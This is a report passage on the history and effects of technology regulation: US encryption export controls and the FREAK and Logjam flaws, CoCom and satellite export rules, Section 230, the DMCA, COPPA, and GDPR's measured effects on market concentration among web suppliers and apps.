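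Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the best example of a rival that gained from the controls. German banks wanted stronger encryption than the export versions of American browsers offered, and Brokat sold it to them. A subcommittee that advised the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. By then encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, because banks that came for the encryption had gone on to buy other products. The availability of strong encryption from foreign firms thus reduced American firms' sales in related markets as well. But Brokat went bankrupt in 2001, after the internet boom ended.

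A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that the American software industry still dominated world markets. It also acknowledged that customers could not judge the strength of encryption and sometimes chose a foreign product because it was labeled as stronger, and that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving their security. The two agencies ran the controls, so the study's admissions are more persuasive than its finding that the industry was still dominant. Together, the studies suggest that the controls cost American firms sales of security products but did little damage to the software industry as a whole.

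### FREAK and Logjam

Web browsers and websites protect their connections with SSL, now called TLS. When a browser connects, it sends a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the website chooses one. In the 1990s, SSL's designers included deliberately weak "export-grade" methods so that American companies could legally export software that used it. Those methods remained in widely used software after 2000, and most people who ran websites did not know they were there.

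In March 2015 researchers led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan, at the French institute INRIA, announced a flaw they called FREAK. They blamed methods introduced "under the pressure of US government" agencies, according to a news report that quotes their paper (Lever, 2015). An attacker must first get between the browser and the website, for example by controlling a wireless network. When the browser requests strong encryption, the attacker changes the request to export-grade encryption, and the website answers with a 512-bit public key. Browsers should reject a weak key they did not request, but a bug made several of them accept it. The attacker can then factor the key, recover the connection's secret and read or alter all the traffic.

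In 1999, an international team took months to factor a 512-bit number. By 2015, anyone could do it in about seven hours by renting about $100 of computing time.

Logjam, which a larger team announced that May, attacks a different way of agreeing on keys. It exploits a flaw in TLS itself, so every major browser was vulnerable. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that most of the work of breaking such a connection depends only on a large prime number that the website uses. Of the vulnerable sites, 92 percent used one of two primes. The researchers spent about a week of computing on each prime and could then break an individual connection in about a minute.

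| | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the million most popular sites exposed | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Share of all servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| What went wrong | Browsers accepted a weak key they had not requested | TLS did not show browsers which strength the website had chosen |

The FREAK figures come from scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) on the day of the announcement. Within a week, website operators had cut the vulnerable share of trusted servers to 6.5 percent. The vulnerable sites included NSA.gov and FBI.gov, according to the Benton Institute's *"FREAK" flaw undermines security for Apple and Google users, researchers discover*.

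In March 2015 the Australian state of New South Wales used one of the exposed systems to let some people vote online in an election. The voting site was secure, but it loaded a visitor-counting program from another company's server, which still accepted export-grade keys. Halderman and Teague (2015), in *The New South Wales iVote System*, showed on a practice version of the site that an attacker could use this program to change votes without the voter noticing. Officials removed the program the day after the researchers reported the problem, but by then people had cast about 66,000 votes. The last seat in the upper house was decided by 3,177 votes. The researchers do not know whether anyone tampered with the election.

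The export rules are not the only cause of these flaws. The most common of the weak primes entered Apache, a popular program for running websites, in 2005, five years after the government had lifted the limit. Programmers kept adding and supporting the old methods to stay compatible with old software, and because they thought it harmless. The browser bug was an ordinary mistake. But *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), by one of the Logjam researchers, points out that the version of SSL behind FREAK dates from the middle of Bernstein's lawsuit, and that the flaw would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules by then. Another flaw, DROWN, also exploited export-grade methods, and in March 2016 it exposed a third of all servers that offered encrypted web pages.

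Nobody has publicly traced a theft to any of the three flaws. Bernstein opposed the controls because they helped attackers, but he also says that in 1999 many other software weaknesses were cheaper to exploit than a 512-bit key. The proven harm is therefore limited to the risk that millions of people unknowingly ran and the work of removing it.

### What the intelligence agencies gained

In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) compare the encryption controls with the June 2026 US order restricting foreign access to two AI models. They say the encryption controls failed because people could copy and share software at almost no cost. But officials wanted to delay foreigners' access to strong encryption, and the controls failed only if the aim was to prevent it permanently. Diffie and Landau, who criticized the policy, call the controls "remarkably effective" at reducing the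 use of encryption both abroad and at home.

Encryption was rare while the controls lasted. In late 1996, only a tenth of about 650,000 public websites offered it, according to Denning. The FBI's computer specialists encountered it in 2 percent of 350 cases in 1994 and in 5 to 6 percent of 500 cases in 1996, an increase from about 7 cases to between 25 and 30.

The controls explain only part of encryption's slow adoption. Encryption was also difficult to build into products, and it is of little use to one person until many others have it. If the controls had been the main obstacle, use should have risen sharply soon after they ended in 2000, but in 2015 browsers still loaded fewer than half of all web pages over encrypted connections. The share then rose quickly, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American surveillance and free certificates had made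 encryption easy for small sites.

The intelligence is secret, so nobody outside the agencies can weigh it against the harm. The controls did not make it easier for foreign governments to hide their messages, so they did not backfire on their own target. They may have caused a larger harm by weakening the security of ordinary users, but the evidence does not settle that. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) reports that the NSA moved in the mid-1990s from delaying encryption to helping secure private communications in the United States. In the 2000s, however, the agency also promoted an algorithm that it could break.

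Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, has suggested that ending the controls also did harm. In 2024 she argued that strong encryption made possible the growth of online commerce and of the corporate databases used for mass surveillance. Bernstein replies on his cr.yp.to blog that Amazon's revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls still applied, and that credit agencies were already compiling files on Americans in the 1960s. His reply is convincing about the timing, and the Amazon figures also weaken companies' earlier claim that weak encryption would hold back online trade, since customers evidently bought anyway.

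### CoCom and the control of machines

Controls on hardware have a better record. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies limited sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Galeev and Sastry judge in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although officials complained throughout that it did not.

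The complaints were well founded. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and of its 17 members only the United States controlled what happened to goods after their first sale. Soviet agents bought Western computers through third countries or with false papers. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools, which helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The Norwegian paperwork described the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant. The United States imposed sanctions on both companies but overlooked most other breaches.

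A smuggled computer serves one user and needs spare parts and people who know how to run it. Soviet archives show that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all tried to get the same IBM computer, sometimes bidding against each other. PGP could be copied, so once one person had taken it out of the United States, anyone abroad with a computer could get it.

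The allies also cooperated more on controlling hardware than on controlling encryption software. CoCom's rules exempted mass-market encryption software, though the United States restricted exports of its own. In December 1998 the 33 members of CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agreed to review exports of such software with keys longer than 64 bits, but by then hundreds of foreign encryption products were on sale.

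It is still hard to say how much CoCom achieved. Soviet computers lagged far behind Western ones, as CoCom's founders had hoped, but central planning would have slowed the Soviet industry anyway. The same waste that made smuggled computers less useful also held back Soviet-built ones.

### Satellites on the Munitions List, 1999 to 2014

The United States then tried a strict hardware control without its allies. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after launch. The manufacturer, Space Systems/Loral, helped the Chinese find out why, and critics in Congress said the help could improve China's missiles. Commercial satellites had recently moved to the Commerce Department's list. Congress moved them and their parts back to the Munitions List, effective March 1999.

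The control also affected foreign manufacturers. A European company that used one American component needed American permission to sell the finished satellite, and could not launch it from China. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. The control had encouraged a foreign company to replace American suppliers, and China still launched several of its satellites.

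The American share of the commercial satellite market fell sharply, from well over half in the late 1990s to about half or less in the following decade, though estimates differ. The controls do not account for the whole decline. Demand for satellites collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended around 2001, and European manufacturers were merging and improving at the same time. In a government survey covering 2003 to 2006, American companies estimated that they lost about $600 million a year in foreign sales, a figure that depends on their guesses about which orders they would have won.

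Export licensing cost small suppliers the most relative to their sales. A large manufacturer could employ a department of licensing specialists, while a firm that made one type of valve or sensor needed much the same expertise for a few foreign orders. Some small firms stopped selling abroad. The same kind of fixed compliance cost kept universities and small breeders out of GM crops.

American control of satellite navigation also led other countries to build substitutes. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, while Russia revived its system and China built another.

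In late 2012 Congress passed a law allowing the president to take satellites off the Munitions List, and most commercial ones returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. The ban on sending them to China, the part of the policy most closely tied to the 1996 crash, stayed in place. Congress could have kept that ban without requiring a munitions licence for every sale to an ally.

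## US internet law, 1996 to 1998

Between February 1996 and October 1998, while the limits on exporting encryption still applied, Congress wrote four sets of rules for the internet. They covered indecent material, liability for what users post, digital copying and children's personal data. The results ranged from a ban that courts blocked almost at once to a legal protection that websites still rely on. Much of the difference comes from what triggered each rule and who could invoke it.

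| Measure | What it did | Who could invoke it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Made it a crime to expose minors to indecent material online | Federal prosecutors | Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban in 1997 |
| Section 230 of the same act | Blocks most lawsuits against websites over what users post | Any website that someone sues | In force, though courts disagree about its scope |
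| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, 1998 | Banned breaking digital locks on copyrighted works | Companies that use the locks, and prosecutors | In force, with temporary exemptions |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | Required a parent's consent before sites collect data from under-13s | Federal Trade Commission and the states | In force, under a rule revised in 2025 |

### The indecency ban

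Senator James Exon of Nebraska proposed the ban, and the Senate adopted it in June 1995 by 84 votes to 16. Anyone who knowingly sent an "indecent" message to a person under 18, or displayed "patently offensive" sexual material where minors could see it, faced up to two years in prison. Defendants could avoid conviction by showing that they had taken effective steps to keep minors out or had checked ages, for example by requiring a credit card.

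The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and three federal judges blocked the ban before prosecutors could use it. The Supreme Court upheld their decision in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). The act did not define "indecent", so nobody could be sure what was legal, and the threat of prison would have kept cautious people silent. The ban would also have suppressed much speech that adults had a right to exchange. Most online forums were open to anyone, so an opponent of a discussion could have shut it down by announcing that a child was present.

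The government answered that speakers could check ages. The Court replied that some commercial pornographers already did so, but that most noncommercial publishers could not afford to. It expected software that let parents block material to become widely available soon, and noted that Congress had held no hearings on the ban's particular problems. The government also argued that indecency was slowing the internet's growth by driving people away. The Court rejected this because the number of host computers had risen from about 300 in 1981 to 9.4 million in 1996.

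Two justices would have kept the ban for messages that an adult knew were going only to minors, but no justice defended the whole ban. Judges had stopped it before it could backfire.

The finding about age checks did not last. In June 2025 the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic sites verify visitors' ages. The majority noted that the technology had changed a great deal and that Texas had restricted a narrower range of material than Congress did in 1996.

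### Two lawsuits and Section 230

Two members of the House, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wanted online companies to remove offensive material themselves. Two court rulings had made that risky. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its service, because it had not reviewed the newsletter and was more like a bookshop than a publisher. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that Prodigy was a publisher and could be liable. An anonymous user of its bulletin board had accused a brokerage firm of fraud, and Prodigy, which advertised itself as a family service, used software and volunteers to screen what people posted. (The firm's founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

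An online service was therefore safer if it moderated nothing. Cox and Wyden's proposal, which the House passed by 420 to 4, removed that penalty for moderating, and negotiators put it in the same act as Exon's ban. Under the resulting law, Section 230, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided. If a diner posts a false review accusing a restaurant of poisoning people, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the review site, however the site moderates its other reviews. A second provision protects sites that remove material in good faith. Section 230 does not protect sites from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, and since 2018 it has excluded some claims about sex trafficking.

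Judges soon read Section 230 broadly. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received abusive calls about every two minutes and said AOL had been too slow to remove the posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the law protected AOL even after he had complained. The court reasoned that if complaints created liability, services would delete whatever anyone objected to.

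Copyright law gives some evidence for that prediction, because the 1998 copyright act protects hosts only if they remove material after a complaint. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a large sample of these complaints in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) and found that almost 30 percent were of questionable validity, and about 4 percent targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work. The court's choice protected lawful speech, but it left Zeran with no effective remedy because nobody identified the person who had posted the advertisements.

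### Did Section 230 help new firms or shelter giants?

Section 230 did not entrench the leading online services of 1996. CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL all faded within about a decade. Wikipedia, Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, all founded between 2001 and 2005, grew by publishing what their users posted.

It is hard to say whether American internet companies would have grown without these legal protections. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that American courts and legislators gave internet companies more legal freedom than their counterparts in Europe and Asia did. But the United States also had more venture capital and a large market with one language.

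The best measurement of investors' reactions concerns copyright. Josh Lerner of Harvard compared venture investment in American and European cloud computing before and after a 2008 American ruling that made it legally safer to store customers' recordings remotely. In 2011 he estimated that the ruling had increased American investment by between $728 million and $1.3 billion over about two and a half years. A technology trade body released the study, so it deserves some caution, but comparing the changes in the two regions is a sound method. The study suggests that investors care about legal risk.

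Legal costs burden a small company far more than one like Meta, and can badly hurt it even if it wins. Universal Music sued the video site Veoh in 2007 over videos that users had uploaded. A judge ruled for Veoh in September 2009, but the company was bankrupt within months, and its founder blamed the litigation. Section 230 does not cover copyright, so Veoh had to defend itself at length. In a defamation case, a site can usually ask a judge to dismiss the claim at the start. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, has estimated that seeking early dismissal costs $15,000 to $80,000, while a case that goes through the exchange of evidence can cost over $500,000.

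Large companies nevertheless gain the most from Section 230 in absolute terms, because they host the most material. Repeal would expose them to more claims, but they could afford the lawyers and moderators. *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users' Speech* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, argues that repeal would strengthen the largest firms' monopoly power. Facebook's behaviour partly supports this. It backed the 2018 exception for sex trafficking, and in 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed that large platforms should keep the protection only if they had systems to find and remove illegal material, which Facebook already had.

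The 2018 exception is also a small test of what happens when Congress narrows the law. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the final vote. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. It also found that sites selling sex had moved abroad, where police had trouble obtaining evidence. The FBI's seizure of Backpage, the market leader, probably contributed as much to that move as the law did.

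### Section 230 in 2026

The Supreme Court first took up Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 but declined to say whether it covers recommendation algorithms, as Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision* explains. Lower courts have since had to decide how the law applies to lawsuits that blame a site's design rather than a particular post.

According to Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), nearly every state has sued social media companies since 2022, alleging that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay addict young people. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the user was addicted to what other people had posted, not to the platforms. In April the highest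 court in Massachusetts ruled unanimously that Section 230 did not block the state's suit, because the claims concerned harm from Meta's own conduct. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the court for interpreting Section 230's 1996 text afresh after more than a thousand earlier decisions.

Nevada's supreme court also ruled against Meta, which asked the US Supreme Court in August to take the case. By Meta's count, courts have split eight to four in favour of its broader reading of Section 230. Meta objects that Nevada's judges treated the features as its own choices, which Section 230 doesn't cover, but not as speech protected by the First Amendment. The objection is fair in suits over which posts a site recommends, since choosing posts resembles editing. It is weaker for autoplay, because a company can make a design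 choice without expressing anything.

Two other court decisions favoured the platforms. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that Section 230 protects X from several claims over child sexual abuse images (Mealey's, *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA*, 2026). In July a federal appeals court blocked a Texas law requiring platforms to monitor and filter material. Calvert says in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* (2026) that the dissent in that case would undermine Section 230.

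A procedural ruling in August may matter most to small sites. The federal appeals court for the western states held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. About 2,400 addiction suits could therefore proceed (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that sites without Meta's money will remove lawful posts to avoid legal costs. Mike Masnick, on the technology blog Techdirt, says early dismissal was the whole point of the law. Both may overstate the damage, because trial judges can still dismiss claims at the start. But if a judge wrongly refuses, a small site may now have to pay for a full trial before anyone corrects the mistake.

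Members of Congress from both parties want to replace Section 230. One Senate bill would repeal it two years after the bill's enactment, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset Section 230 Act*. Rep. Hageman's office says of a similar House bill that a sunset clause would force Congress to act on serious reform that outside interests would otherwise block. That is a reasonable answer to lobbying, but an expiry date would also leave new companies unsure of their legal position while they were raising money.

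### The Clinton administration's framework

On 1 July 1997, five days after the Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban, the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton, had led the work. The framework said that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions, and that any necessary law should be predictable, minimal and simple. It was not legally binding, but Congress followed part of it in 1998 by temporarily barring new taxes on internet access.

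In a RAND Corporation study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) says the early internet may be a best case for technology governance led by the private sector. He gives much of the credit to public money. The government paid for the early research, was an important first customer, and then transferred control to private bodies. Those bodies sometimes refused the government's requests, including one to make lawful access to communications easier. The internet's success is therefore poor evidence that government should stay away from a new technology.

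In the framework, the administration also made exceptions to its own principles. It supported government access to encryption keys and new international copyright treaties. It preferred to let industry regulate itself on privacy, but warned that it might act if companies failed to protect children. Congress passed laws on copyright and children's privacy the following year.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

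The Digital Millennium Copyright Act implemented two 1996 copyright treaties. It bans breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD, and selling tools for that purpose. The wording does not mention any intent to copy illegally. Copyright protects software, and almost any electronic product contains software, so a manufacturer could put a lock on an ordinary product and claim the act's protection. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, warned in 1999 that the ban was too broad and its exceptions too narrow.

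In September 2000 a group of music and electronics companies invited the public to try to remove the hidden marks they planned to put in digital music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, succeeded with colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. The team gave up the chance of a cash prize, which would have required secrecy. When they prepared to present their paper in April 2001, a recording industry lawyer wrote that publishing it could expose them to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They withdrew the paper and sued for the right to publish it. The industry said it had never intended to sue, the team presented the paper that August, and a judge dismissed the case because no dispute remained.

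Nobody ever punished Felten, but the threat affected his later work. In 2005 he and his student Alex Halderman found that Sony BMG's music CDs installed copy protection that made Windows computers less secure. They delayed publishing for nearly a month while they consulted lawyers about the act. Another researcher revealed the problem first, on 31 October, when the software was already on hundreds of thousands of networks. The act was meant to protect music, but it had helped to keep people who bought the CDs from learning for several weeks that their computers were vulnerable.

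Two companies used the act against makers of compatible products. Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges with a chip that its printers checked, so that customers could not refill them. Static Control sold a chip that imitated Lexmark's, and in early 2003 a judge ordered it to stop. Chamberlain made garage door openers whose signal changed with each use, and sued Skylink, which sold a universal remote that opened the same doors.

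Both manufacturers lost on appeal in 2004. One court found that Lexmark's chip did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software from its memory. The other held that Chamberlain had to show that the access was connected to copyright infringement, and that homeowners had the right to open their own garages. The courts had fixed much of the law's drafting, but by then Static Control had spent about twenty months under the order. A different appeals court rejected the Chamberlain reasoning in 2010, in a case about software that played a computer game automatically, so rivals' protection still varies across the country.

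Congress had foreseen some trouble and included what a House committee called a "fail-safe" mechanism. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban. The Librarian granted two narrow exemptions in 2000, and later ones allowed people to unlock phones, repair vehicles and do security research in good faith. However, each exemption from the permanent ban expires after three years. In 2012 the Librarian let the phone exemption lapse for new phones. More than 100,000 people petitioned the White House, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014. An exemption also covers only breaking a lock. A farmer may lawfully bypass a lock to repair a tractor, but a company that sells farmers a tool for doing so may still be breaking the law.

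The research exemption took effect in 2016, fifteen years after Felten withdrew his paper. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the ban violates the First Amendment on its face. Programs for copying DVDs have been online since 1999, and record companies had dropped locks from most music downloads by 2009. Streaming services still use locks, so the ban may help them, but nobody has measured how much copying it prevents.

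### The children's privacy act

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, examined 212 websites for children. It found that 89 percent collected personal information and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it. Congress responded that October with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires sites to get a parent's verifiable consent, such as a signed form or a card payment, before collecting personal data from a child under 13. The act applies to sites aimed at children, and to other sites whose operators actually know that a user is under 13.

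A general-audience site could avoid the duty by banning younger children and asking for a date of birth. A ban cost almost nothing, while obtaining consent was a fixed compliance cost. When Facebook opened to the public in 2006, it set a minimum age of 13, as many other sites did.

danah boyd of Microsoft Research and three colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 in *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (2011). More than a third said their child had joined Facebook before turning 13, and 68 percent of those parents had helped to create the account. Among parents of 12-year-olds, 55 percent said their child had an account. Only about half of all the parents thought Facebook had a minimum age, and a third of those took it for a recommendation. Asked about age limits on online services in general, 78 percent could accept a child breaking them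 in some circumstances.

Parents might understate how much their children did without them, and boyd's employer had an interest in lighter rules. But the survey is good evidence that many families worked around the limit together. The law was supposed to give parents control over the data that sites collected. Instead, a parent who helped with a false birth date let Facebook treat the child as a teenager, with none of the act's protections. The false age also persists, so a 10-year-old registered as 13 will be listed as 18 at age 15 and may then be shown material meant for adults. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that a third of children aged 8 to 17 with social media profiles had an adult's age on them.

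The survey cannot show that children would have been better off without the act, because Facebook might have admitted 10-year-olds openly and collected the same data. Sites made for children did have to change, and the FTC has fined those that did not. YouTube paid $170 million in 2019 and then stopped showing personalised advertisements on children's videos. In *COPPAcalypse?*, Garrett Johnson and colleagues compared children's channels with others and estimated that the children's channels produced about 13 percent less content and lost about a fifth of their views. This hurt the people who made the videos, but YouTube had also stopped the tracking that the law was meant to prevent.

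The FTC revised its children's privacy rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply. They now need a parent's separate consent before giving a child's data to most third parties, such as advertisers, and they may not keep the data indefinitely. The rule still covers only children under 13, and a general-audience site still has no duty under it unless it knows that a user is that young.

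Congress is also considering broader rules for platforms that minors use. The House passed a package in June 2026, and in August a Senate committee unanimously approved its own Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Joe Mullin argues on Techdirt that the House package would push companies to check every user's age, although one part of it explicitly does not require this. His concern is plausible because the package has different age rules for different services, and checking everyone may be the safest way to comply. Age checks would close the loophole found in the survey, but adults would also have to prove who they are.

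### Was there too little early law?

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) draw the opposite lesson from this period in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They argue that the United States never properly regulated the markets behind the web, including search, social media and the trade in personal data, and that this led to concentrated markets and widespread corporate surveillance.

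Their case is strongest on privacy. In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a general online privacy law, after finding that only a fifth of the commercial sites in its main sample followed all four basic practices: telling users about data collection, offering a choice, allowing access and keeping the data secure. A new chairman dropped the request in 2001, and Congress has never passed such a law. The agency had evidence of the problem and a proposed remedy when Google was two years old and Facebook did not yet exist, so Collingridge's dilemma does not excuse the delay.

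The argument is weaker on market concentration. Europe has had a general data protection law since 1995, yet Europeans mostly use the same American search engine and social networks. That law was enforced unevenly for many years, so it is an imperfect test of what an American law might have done. Enforcement of existing competition law is a better candidate for what was missing. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying phone and browser companies to make it the default search engine. Those payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. The government did not sue until 2020. It also allowed Facebook to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. When it later tried to undo those purchases, a judge ruled in November 2025 that it had not shown that Meta currently held a monopoly.

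## European data protection law and market concentration

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the kind of general privacy law that American regulators asked Congress for in 2000 and never got. It replaced a 1995 directive and took effect on 25 May 2018. The web's main businesses were well established by then, which makes it a later rule than the others in this report. It belongs here because economists have measured its effect on competition more closely than that of most technology rules. They could do this because outsiders can see which companies a website deals with.

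### What the law requires

A company needs a legal ground to handle the personal data of people in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. Personal data include IP addresses and the identifying numbers in cookies, the small files that websites store in visitors' browsers. Regulators regard consent as the proper ground for online tracking. Visitors have to opt in, and the request must list the purposes and every outside company that will process the data. People can also ask to see, correct, delete or transfer their data, and companies should collect no more than they need. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Under the old directive, the maximum ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country.

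Most websites rely on outside suppliers. When someone opens a news page, the browser also contacts companies that sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos, and many of these companies recognise the visitor by a cookie. Apps send data to similar companies.

### What people expected

When the European Commission proposed the law in 2012, it stressed that a single law would help competition by replacing differing national ones, which burdened small firms most.

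In 2015, a year before the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker published a model in which consent rules favour firms that offer many services. Agreeing to a request takes a user about the same effort whether the company offers one service or twenty, so users have less reason to agree when it offers only one.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, offer liability as another reason for concentration. A website can share legal responsibility for how its suppliers handle visitors' data. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that a website with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook. A website cannot inspect its suppliers' computers, so it may prefer a large supplier with a legal department. Moving data within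 one company is also less risky than passing it to another, which suits a firm like Google that sells both advertising and visitor statistics. Part of the cost of complying is also fixed, like the cost of getting a modified crop approved.

### The concentration index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms:

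HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ², where each s is a firm's share in percent.

If three firms have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the smallest firm leaves and its customers split between the other two in proportion to their shares, those shares become 62.5 and 37.5 percent, and the index rises to about 5,300. A monopoly scores 10,000. In 2018 American competition authorities considered a market highly concentrated if its index was above 2,500, and in concentrated markets they looked closely at mergers that added more than 100 points.

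The index depends only on market shares, so it can rise while every firm is losing customers, as it did after the GDPR took effect.

### Websites and their suppliers

For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned about 27,000 websites, mostly the most visited sites in each EU country. Their software opened each homepage as if from France and recorded every supplier the browser contacted. They scanned the sites once just before the law took effect and 13 more times by early December 2018.

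| | Just before | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising suppliers per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Index, all suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Index, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Index, visitor statistics | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |

Within a week, websites had dropped about 15 percent of their suppliers, and the concentration index for all suppliers had risen 17 percent. About three quarters of the drop came within a few days of the deadline, which makes it hard to attribute to anything other than the law. Websites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Google also lost customers, and the share of sites using its visitor statistics fell from 78 to 72 percent. But smaller suppliers lost proportionally more, so Google's share of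 links between websites and suppliers rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent.

The index of 146 is low partly because the researchers counted each Google product as a separate supplier. If they had counted Google as one firm, it alone would have contributed about 830 points before the law and 1,020 a week later.

By the end of the year, the number of suppliers and the overall index were back where they started. Only advertising, which regulators were watching most closely, remained about 6 percent more concentrated. The recovery is less complete than it looks because the use of suppliers had been growing by about 6 percent a year and would probably have been higher by December without the law. Websites also restored only a third of the links they had cut in the first week. Most of the recovery came from websites adding suppliers they had not used before, so many of the suppliers that lost customers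 did not get them back.

Legal risk seems to be one reason websites favoured large suppliers. In the study, the concentration index rose 19 percent among suppliers that probably used personal data and 6 percent among the rest. Consent requests seem to have mattered little, because concentration rose by about the same amount on sites with and without a consent tool. Websites chose their suppliers before visitors made any choice about consent. Websites may also have thought that Google's products were better.

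Websites with few European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as websites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with little European business risked a large fine for a small gain.

The study's main weakness is that it has no control group, because websites outside Europe also changed their practices, either because they have European visitors or because they prefer to run one version of a site. The before-and-after comparison is convincing for the first week but much less so for December.

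Peukert and colleagues studied more than 110,000 websites over a longer period, from May 2017 to November 2018, and found a much smaller change. The index rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7 percent, and Google's share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent. Google's gain accounts for essentially the whole rise in the index. Google gained the most share in visitor statistics (1.4 percentage points) and lost share in video.

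The two studies' results differ partly because Peukert and colleagues used public data collected by computers in California, which received the pages shown to Americans, while websites often made their deepest cuts only on pages shown to Europeans. They also averaged over six months instead of measuring the first week. But they could check whether something other than the law explained the changes. Piracy websites, which ignore such laws anyway, did not significantly change their use of suppliers in the same period, which suggests that the law caused the changes elsewhere.

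Together, the studies show that the law helped Google relative to its competitors, but modestly, since Google already dominated these markets. Neither study had price data, so they don't show whether websites paid more.

### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of apps available fell by almost a million, or about a third, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. About 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect, compared with the usual 100,000. The number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47 percent.

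The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, so their exit mattered little to users. The apps that were never launched matter more if nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, because halving the number of launches would then also halve the number of successful apps. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, which is close to half.

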